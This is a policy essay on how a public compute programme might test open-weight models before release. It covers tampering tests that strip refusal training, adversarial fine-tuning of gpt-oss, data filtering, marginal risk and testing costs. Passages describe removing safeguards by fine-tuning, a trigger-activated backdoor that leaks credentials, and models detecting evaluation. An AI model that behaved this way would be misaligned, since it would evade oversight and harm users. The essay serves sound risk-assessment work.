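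Safety training usually keeps some knowledge out of a model's answers without removing it from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, calls the result a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

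In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how general the problem is by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, most of them fairly small. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched 40 settings for the one that did the most damage. They counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five that other researchers had hardened with published defences, scored above 0.74 for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

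That scale measures whether an answer complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is, not whether it would work in a laboratory. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit, some models looked even more harmful but may have lost the skill needed to give useful answers. A compute programme can therefore assume that refusals won't survive, and have its testers focus on what the model can do once they are gone.

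Many university models never had refusal training, so testers of the crop-disease model could probably start on the dangerous questions straight away. They would still have to estimate what the model could do after further training, which depends on who does the training.

### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong team of attackers that had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this team by using OpenAI's own best training methods to make one copy of the larger gpt-oss model as good as they could at biology, and another at hacking.

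They then compared the biology copy with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training for that task.

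Among open-weight models, the copy was generally the strongest, though often not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on one benchmark and was slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on another. It clearly beat the others only on a new set of troubleshooting questions that PhD biologists had written from their own laboratory work. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

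The copy trained on hacking problems hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The copy failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time poorly or giving up on a promising approach, and the training did little to fix these. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the copy would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of their professional-level hacking challenges.

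OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is the most thorough test of its kind that a developer has described in public, but some of its flaws exaggerate the risk of releasing gpt-oss and others understate it. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But they also used small training sets and fairly simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined attacker might do.

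OpenAI also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to check the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent recommendations. But OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

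The most serious gap METR found was that OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds for High biological capability, which OpenAI said it had set in advance. Outsiders could therefore see the scores but could not check the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

METR also noted that OpenAI's assumptions omitted the case where a biology start-up extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the improved weights for others to build on. This is an ordinary use of an open-weight model, and people who later misused the improved version would need much less skill and money than the start-up.

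Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A compute programme could write one or two such profiles into its call for proposals. Without a set profile, a group could pass the test by choosing a weak attacker, or dispute a failure by arguing that the testers had assumed an unrealistically capable one.

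### Which safeguards stay with the weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed what developers can still rely on after release.

| Safeguard | What happens once other people have the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Training the model to refuse | Further training removes it, sometimes by accident |
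| Unlearning, and other training meant to resist tampering | In outside tests, it lasts for several hundred steps of further training at best |
| Filtering the original training data | It lasts much longer, but does not help when someone supplies the missing information |
| Suppressing a subject throughout the original training | It looks promising in small models, but there are no results yet for large ones |

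People who invent defences often report that their methods last for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A funder should therefore not accept a developer's own figure for how long a safeguard lasts.

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others after removing documents about biology that someone might use for weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. For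 the last stage of training, they also tried a gentler filter in which a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents, which roughly halved the number removed. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions used to estimate knowledge of biological weapons, they did much worse, and no better than chance in one format. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

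Needing 10,000 training steps is still not a large obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for very little money. They think good training material may be harder to get, since the fairly harmless research data and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with the question, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful material internally, prevented the models from using the abstract this way. But nothing they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. They add that someone who already has the right document may not need much help from a model.

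OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but the two cases are hard to compare because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed.

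The strict filter would remove most of the plant pathologists' training data, because "pathogen" is on its list of terms. Even a good filter that works on whole documents can remove too much, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore proposes removing individual tokens instead.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models to be bad at one subject as the models learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After filtering out the most medical fifth of their data, they took one training step in the opposite direction every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

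At about one billion parameters, a model that had only been through filtering caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model that had also been through suppression needed about 2.1 million tokens, over 20 times as many. Unlearning after training gave an advantage of only about 1.5 times. The benefit of suppression grew with model size, and at 113 million parameters it was three times.

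Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. A group that suppressed knowledge of human diseases in a crop-disease model might also weaken its knowledge of plant diseases. Results from models this small don't establish that the trend continues in one a hundred times larger.

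### Where measurement is weakest

A filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens in *DETER* but resisted 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. These figures are not directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions about biological threats. A model can presumably pick up the style of medical papers long before it learns much medicine. The researchers also filtered different subjects, and medicine takes up far more of ordinary text than biological weapons do.

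Casper and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the field. Researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing power or effort, and small changes in an attack's settings can reverse a result. Most have studied only fine-tuning, although people also modify models by merging them with others or compressing them. Without a common standard, a funder that asks for "a tampering test" could receive anything from a few hours of testing to a study like OpenAI's.

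Few developers report tampering tests. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for popular models from ten leading open-weight developers, as of October 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only gpt-oss had a reported tampering test. Some of the others may have run tests without publishing them.

Flawed test questions can also make a model that knows nothing about biology look dangerously well informed. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picked the longest answer on a widely used biology test would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that models could answer without reading them.

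Some faults are nearly impossible to find by prompting the model. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model disclosed a user's project credentials when its input contained a particular trigger, and testers who didn't know the trigger would have had little chance of activating the backdoor.

### Three ways to get the answer wrong

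In the formula for when a gate is worthwhile, s is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model, and f is the chance that it fails a safe one. Testers can get a result wrong in three ways, and each affects s and f differently.

Testers can miss an ability that the model already has because they trained it badly, asked the wrong questions or mistook a refusal for inability. Some advanced models can also detect when they are being tested. All of this lowers s, the share of dangerous models that the test catches. With the invented numbers used earlier, a gate on open weights is worth having as long as s is above about 0.4, so the test can miss more than half of the dangerous models. If the developers trained the model well to refuse, a test of the model as shipped could easily fall below that threshold.

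Tests before release can also miss abilities that appear only later, when people find better ways to train the released weights further or connect them to search engines and other software. Part of the improvement in Wallace and colleagues' biology copy already came from access to a web browser. Testers can't fairly be blamed for missing such abilities, but a dangerous model can still be released as a result.

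Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous on the day of release and ten more become dangerous over the following years. The test catches 12 of the 20 and none of the ten. Counting the ten lowers s, the share of dangerous models that the test catches, from 0.6 to 0.4, but it raises p, the share of models that are dangerous, from 2% to 3%. The gate still prevents the same amount of harm and is as worthwhile as before. But 18 dangerous models get through instead of eight, so people should have less confidence in a model that has passed.

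A funder could respond by also failing models that come close to the threshold. If this caught five of the ten late cases but doubled f to 10%, the net gain would rise only from 4,150 units to 4,300. A safety margin is therefore not obviously worthwhile unless the testers have good reason to think a model will improve a lot with better tools.

The remaining error is failing a harmless model, which raises f. With the same starting numbers as before, the gate is no longer worthwhile once f is above about 9%. Scientific models could quite easily push f past that level, because most of the test questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. A model that is good at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols is useful to every biologist, and it would score well on one of the benchmarks that OpenAI watched most closely. If testers assume a very strong attacker, they will catch more dangerous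 models but also fail some that no real attacker would spend a million dollars on.

Testers can reduce the first and last of these errors with more work, for example by having biologists read the answers instead of relying on a score. But before release, they cannot rule out the effect of tools that nobody has built yet.

### Release, delay or retrain

Zhang reports that even Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A university with a few months and a borrowed tester will not do better, at least with a model of similar ability, so its funder needs a standard that does not require proof that the model is safe.

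I think a reasonable standard for release is that the model scores clearly below a published threshold after testers modify it as the attacker described in the call for proposals would. The testers should also show that their modifications worked, because a low score means very little if the modified model still refuses half the questions. They should report whether its scores had stopped improving by the end of the extra training, since a score that is still climbing is only a lower bound.

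The approval should cover one particular file. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which was close enough for their purpose, but a group that trains on new data after the test has a different model from the one tested. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend retesting the affected parts after any important change to the data, the training method or the tools a model can use. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users check that the file they download is the one the developer published. A programme could require the group to sign the version that passed.

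Delaying a release makes sense when more testing could change the decision. For example, scores might be close to the threshold or still rising when the testers ran out of computing time, or two tests of the same ability might disagree. In each case, the testers should name the experiment that would resolve the uncertainty and say when they will finish it. If they can't think of one, waiting will not help, and the funder has to decide based on the existing evidence.

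If the modified model is clearly over the threshold, the group can't fix the problem by training the model to refuse more often, because the next tampering test would give the same result. It would have to remove the data that gave the model the dangerous ability and train it again. This works only if that data can be separated from what the model needs for its intended use. Material on biological weapons overlaps somewhat with material on crop diseases, but a careful filter could probably keep most of what plant breeders need. Attack and defence in cybersecurity are much harder to separate, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. A group with a dangerous cybersecurity model may have no better option than to keep the weights private and offer access to people it has vetted.

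Retraining is also the one remedy that is rarely available to a public compute project. By the time the plant pathologists got a bad result, their access to the machine would probably have ended, and they would need a second allocation nearly as large as the first. A project that starts from someone else's open-weight model is even more limited, since it can filter the data it adds but not what the original model has already learned.

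The decision about filtering therefore belongs in the January proposal, before the first training run. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 GPUs to filter 550 billion tokens, which is a small addition to most large training projects. Deciding what to leave out is harder. For a crop-disease model, that means asking plant pathologists which pathogen papers their model can do without.

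## How much danger a publicly trained model would add

A model can fail a tampering test and still add very little danger, because people may already be able to download a better one for the same purpose. A funder therefore needs to know how a new model's abilities compare with those of models people can already download.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework for marginal risk has six steps. An assessor first names a threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and looks at the defences that already exist. The assessor then asks what risk the new model adds, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

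Someone might use the crop-disease model to try to make a plant pathogen more damaging. That person already has a search engine, most of the papers the model learned from, and several general-purpose models that can explain them. Border inspections and resistant seed varieties already offer some protection. The model adds danger only if it can do something the search engine, papers, and other models can't, so the testers have to try the same questions with those sources too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

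It also recommends comparing an open-weight release with closed models as well as existing tools. Closed models are more capable, but they should count for less because their developers can refuse requests and ban users, so an attacker can't rely on them. A fairer baseline is the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed, plus whatever else is freely available.

### The gap between open and closed models

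The gap between the best open and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon anyone will be able to download a model with abilities now available only through hosted services.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, the only skill the estimate covers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks, some suited to novices and others to experts, with five attempts at each. The better one, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

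AISI has fewer of these long simulations, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the results don't support conclusions about abilities in other areas, such as biology.

Epoch AI measured general ability, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would have averaged six if Epoch had required the open model to score higher. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models.

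Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap on hacking in October at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had grown since July.

A publicly trained model that matched the best closed ones would make their abilities freely available perhaps half a year earlier than they would otherwise be. One that trailed the best open models would add no new general ability. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, was among the world's largest open language models when it came out in 2022. Public projects have since fallen far behind.

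### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is the obvious model to compare with a large public project. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026). Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot later published them. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions only for large commercial users.

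Four days before Moonshot's deadline, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. This is a rare example of governments testing an open-weight model before release, although they tested the hosted version and did not report any tampering. The results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

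| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of turning browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to compare raw ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders.

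By contrast, Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 beat two leading closed models at rebuilding programs from scratch, CBS News reported. The Decoder offers a possible explanation for the uneven results. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few hacking examples to learn from. The accusation is unproven. Whatever the cause, a high general score doesn't reliably indicate ability in a dangerous subject, so a funder should compare models one subject at a time.

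Z.AI's GLM-5.3 replaced Kimi K3 as the strongest open model for hacking in October, according to Epoch AI. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases. Criminals can already download GLM-5.3, so they have little reason to wait for a university's model.

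A publicly trained model that matched Kimi K3's dangerous ability but was small enough to run on a laptop would add some risk without being any more capable. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill about 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most attackers would have to rent machines or use someone else's service, which leaves records.

### What public machines have produced so far

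The table below covers four language models trained on public machines. The training figures are estimates from their published sizes and token counts.

| Model | Machine | Training operations | What the developers released | Licence | Safety tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 3.9 × 10²³ | Weights, code and part of the data | Forbids a list of harmful uses | Social bias |
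| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2.2 × 10²³ | Weights | Apache 2.0, which is permissive | The model card warns that the developers had not aligned it to human preferences |
| ALIA-40B (2025) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | About 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights and training scripts | Apache 2.0 | Social bias |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights, unfinished versions, code and scripts for preparing the data | Permissive | Safety benchmarks and spot tests for harmful answers |

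The tests in the last column mostly examine what a model says as released, which is very different from OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. Apertus has the most thorough tests. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked at both malicious and misguided uses and reported faults in existing safety-testing tools. They also advise against deploying the model without additional testing, but cannot enforce this.

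Their report confirms the two numbers needed to estimate the training compute, 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the usual rule of six:

**6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

The GPU time used for training provides a separate check on this estimate. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the main run took about three months and over six million GPU hours. At a full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those GPUs could have done 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate implies that they achieved about 29% of that, which is plausible for a shared scientific machine whose engineers were fixing storage and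 network problems during the run.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, but calls this figure speculative. Apertus used about one-eightieth as much.

That comparison makes public projects look further from the open frontier than they are. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly less than the figure for Apertus. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim only that Apertus comes close to the best *fully open* models on multilingual tests and matches or beats some open-weight ones. The gap in performance must come largely from the data, the design and the training methods. The Apertus team also had other goals. It gave about 40% of its training text to languages other than English and left out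 websites whose owners had opted out.

Two recent South Korean models suggest that better methods can substitute for a lot of computing. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token, so the estimate counts only those. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or a quarter of the Apertus figure. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 15 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about a seventh of the Apertus figure. The developers present both models as part of a national effort to build "sovereign AI" and claim that they compete with strong open-weight models. If these claims about their own work are even roughly right, a public project could reach the open frontier on a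 machine that already exists, regardless of who owned the machines these two companies used.

### Larger machines and longer allocations

Apertus was trained on at most 4,096 GPUs, and Alps has 10,752 of the same kind. A project that used all of them for a year, at the same efficiency, could do almost 10²⁶ operations, nearly 16 times the figure for Apertus and a fifth of that for Grok 4. This is an upper limit, and a project is unlikely to reach it because no one else could use those chips that year.

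Such a run would be less extreme on planned machines. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has announced Solstice, which would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, each more than twice as fast as those in Alps. A project that used a tenth of Solstice for three months could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. With the whole machine for the same period, it could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

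Longer allocations would matter less than they seem to, because a group can already stop a training run and continue it later. Coles and colleagues describe how each Apertus training job saved its state shortly before its time ran out, and the next job continued from there. A group could do the same between one year's allocation and the next. A funder that screens projects by GPU hours therefore has to count all the hours that went into a model, including those from earlier allocations.

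None of this necessarily raises marginal risk, since private developers are getting larger machines too. A public model trained on Solstice in 2028 would compete with whatever Moonshot and Z.AI had published by then. The public machines would affect marginal risk if the leading open developers stopped publishing their best weights, as DeepSeek's policy allows. A public project that kept publishing could then have the most capable open-weight models without improving any faster than before.

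### Putting marginal risk into the calculation

The earlier formula for when a gate is worthwhile used H for the net harm from releasing a dangerous model, and so took existing models into account without showing how. To see their effect, let H be the total harm that people would do with the model, and let m be the share that existing models and tools would not enable anyway:

**m · p · s · (1 − r) · H > C + f · (1 − p) · V**

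With the invented numbers for open weights, the gate prevented 12 units of harm per model for a loss of 7.9. If we count only the share of that harm, m, that attackers couldn't do without the model, the gate prevents 12m units and stops being worthwhile when m falls below about 0.66. If attackers could do half the harm with Kimi K3 anyway, the gate would prevent only 6 units, which is less than the 7.9 lost.

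This slightly understates the case for the gate, because existing models also reduce what the public loses when the gate wrongly blocks a safe model. A translator who can't download a new model may find an old one nearly as good. If m applies equally to the harm and to this loss, the gate needs an m of only about 0.42. The crop-disease model might be a worse case for the gate, since breeders have few alternatives to it while attackers have many.

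Screening makes a bigger difference. In the earlier example, testing only the models that a quick screen had flagged prevented 10,800 units of harm for a loss of 810, so testing is worthwhile as long as m is above about 0.075. A funder that is unsure how to measure marginal risk can protect itself fairly well by testing only flagged models.

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough value for m. Suppose attackers would use a new model steadily for two years, but another developer would publish an equally capable one after six months. The first release then adds only the first six months of harm, so m is 0.25. That is probably too low, because the early months may be the worst. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities.

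It also means that m depends on the date. A group that applies in January to build something new may find by December that three companies have already published it. The comparison with existing models should be made, or at least repeated, just before release.

### Specialised biology models

Comparisons with Kimi K3 are nearly useless for models that learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. Academic groups have led parts of this field, sometimes with very little computing power. ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design tool from the University of Washington, has fewer than two million parameters.

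Genome models are larger but can still be trained with little compute. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, published one called Evo in 2024. It had about seven billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion letters of DNA, so the rule of six gives about 1.3 × 10²² operations, one five-hundredth of the Apertus figure. Training it would take under 9,000 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its full speed. A small firm could train Evo five times on a single allocation from EuroHPC's fast track.

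Its successor, Evo 2, came out in 2025 with 40 billion parameters and took about a third as much computing as Apertus. It is the kind of model a public programme might support, although its developers trained it on Nvidia's cloud rather than on public compute. They released the weights, code and training data. Before training, they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They reported that the model did poorly on those viruses, as they had intended.

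James Black and colleagues later fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on some of the kind of data that had been excluded. It regained part of its ability to make predictions about such viruses, including ones they had kept out of the fine-tuning. Making these predictions is still far from producing a working virus, but a test of Evo 2 as released would have missed the ability. Filtering also seems to offer less protection here than it did in *Deep Ignorance*, where suitable training text was expensive to produce, because scientists have already collected many of the excluded genomes in public databases.

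Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. The viruses left out of Evo 2's training data include those that attack crops, which the plant pathologists would want more than almost anything else.

For a specialised model that can do something dangerous no published model can, m could be close to 1, but that alone doesn't make the danger large. Using such a model for harm would take laboratory skill that most people lack, and an expert who has the skill may not need the model. These considerations lower p and H, though biologists disagree about how much. A funder should still compare a biology model with the best published model for the same task, and shouldn't exempt one for being small or for scoring badly on tests designed for chatbots.

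### Many small additions

The most serious objection to relying on marginal risk is that it can justify approving every step towards a bad outcome. Suppose ten releases each contribute a tenth of a dangerous ability that would do 1,000 units of harm. Each release has an m of 0.1, so the gate isn't worthwhile for any of them, although together they do all the harm.

A similar problem arises when a funder limits how much better a new model can be at a dangerous task than the best one already published. If the limit is 10%, ten releases in a row can multiply the score by about 2.6 without breaking the rule. Each developer can also point to the others and argue that its own model changes nothing.

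The low value of m correctly describes a public programme's choice if the other nine releases come from companies in several countries. Blocking the tenth would then prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the programme would give up the benefits of its own model. The low value doesn't describe the choice correctly when the releases come from the same programme or from funders that could act together, because that programme or those funders can prevent much more than a tenth of the harm. EuroHPC can't control what Moonshot publishes, but it can assess a series of genome models from its own users as a whole.

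To stop the limit from gradually rising, a programme could use a fixed baseline, comparing each new model with the best one available on a set date, say January 2026. But by the end of that year, this rule would block models that were plainly weaker than something anyone could download. It might be better to use the current baseline for most decisions and add an absolute ceiling for a few abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A model above the ceiling would be blocked even if someone else had already published a similar one.

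## Who would bear the cost of testing

If a programme requires a test without providing extra funding, the research group, which usually has less money than anyone else involved, has to pay for it. People who had no say in the requirement, such as the plant breeders who need the crop-disease model, then wait longer.

| Cost | Who pays if the programme provides nothing extra | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
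| Staff time | The group, for paperwork and answering questions, and for the tester's specialists if the tester charges a fee | The tester, if it works for free |
| Computing for the tests | The group, out of its allocation | Other applicants, if the computing centre adds hours |
| Delay | The group, whose paper has no model to go with it | People waiting to use the model |
| Legal uncertainty | The university, whose lawyers have to interpret the rule | Users, if the lawyers advise against release |
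| Projects never proposed | Nobody receives a bill | Everyone who would have used the results |

Delay affects some people much more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that reviewers name each group a restriction would affect and list its alternatives before claiming that the restriction buys time. A breeder with no other crop-disease model must wait out the whole delay, while an attacker who can use Kimi K3 instead may not be delayed at all. The length of the delay also matters. Breeders and advisers might hardly notice if a release slips from January to March, but a release in June could come too late for a planting season.

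Unclear rules can already burden European projects. One developer told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that filtering out works whose owners had opted out in ordinary prose would take a significant part of the project's computing budget. They also found that university lawyers, afraid of copyright suits, tend to advise against publishing full training datasets. A vague testing rule could make the same lawyers cautious about releasing weights, especially after a borderline result, because the test report would show that the university knew about the danger.

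### The price of a test

Published prices mostly cover automated tests, in which software sets the tasks and scores the answers. *StealthBench* (2026), a test of AI hacking agents, cost $345 in total for all eight models. *Risky-Bench* (2026) put each model through about 1,000 safety tasks for an estimated $50 to $500. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices a harder test, in which an AI agent has to replicate 20 research papers, at about $9,500.

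These prices are for a single run, and results can vary a lot between runs. Hugging Face estimates that running one large comparison of nine models eight times instead of once would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000. Funders also can't count on testing becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance had dropped sharply.

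A group that tests its own weights uses GPU hours to do so. In 2022, running a broad set of standard tests on BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer, took around 4,200 GPU hours. That would be 8% of the largest allocation on EuroHPC's fast track.

Tampering tests multiply the work, because testers have to examine many altered versions of the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* wants them to cover everything a user could do to the weights, including compressing the model or merging it with another. Hossain and colleagues' search, with nine kinds of tampering and 40 settings for each, would produce 360 versions of a single model. If testers trained each version on 300 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their heaviest attack, one version of a model with seven billion parameters would take:

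**6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations**

An H100 running at 40% of its full speed needs almost nine hours to do this for one version, so all 360 would take about 3,150 GPU hours. That would cost roughly $7,900 at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour. A model the size of Apertus would need ten times as much GPU time, still only about 0.5% of what went into training Apertus.

For a small project, the tampering test would use more computing than the training. Training the seven-billion-parameter version of Tower on 20 billion tokens took about 580 GPU hours by the same arithmetic, and the test would use more than five times as much. This estimate is high, since much shorter attacks usually overcome a model's refusals. But a rule that requires the same test of every model will add the most computing, relative to the size of the project, for groups that adapt an existing model.

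Specialists and test materials can cost more than the GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues' biology material had cost over $200,000 to produce. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp said that to make a harder hacking test, he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A university could not pay that to test one model, but a national testing body might if it could use the flaw to test many models before someone fixed it.

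Axios also reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a company's new model, often through a shared connection that limits how much they can run. Testers with a copy of the weights avoid that limit but need their own GPUs.

### What other reviews have cost researchers

Medical researchers have long needed approval from ethics boards. In *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016) measured the cost of ethics and site-specific approvals for two Australian hospital studies. A survey of nurses about hand hygiene in 50 hospitals spent A$348,000 on approvals, or 38% of its budget. A trial of hospital cleaning at 11 sites spent A$25,000, or 2%, though the process took 313 days.

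Neither study was especially dangerous. Much of the difference came from the number of separate approvals. Repeat applications took up 75% of the time staff spent on approvals in the first study and 90% in the second. One board required more than 7,000 printed pages although it knew another board had already approved the study. A European consortium with a national grant and EuroHPC computing time could face similar duplication if each funder wanted its own test. To avoid this, funders would need to accept one another's results.

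Barnett and colleagues argue that the problem arises because ethics boards have strong reasons to reduce risk and can shift the burden of doing so to applicants. A body that tests AI models would have the same incentive, because people would blame it for one dangerous release but probably not for 50 late ones.

The review itself may be the shortest part of the wait. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 American hospital sites took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, 14 days to get approval and another 30 to start work. Contracts can take longer than approvals. In *Challenges in the Implementation of the NeoOBS Study*, the sites in an international study of newborn infections needed an average of 3.5 months for research approvals and 4.4 months to get contracts signed. A compute programme that negotiated one standard contract with its testers could save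 each group much of that time.

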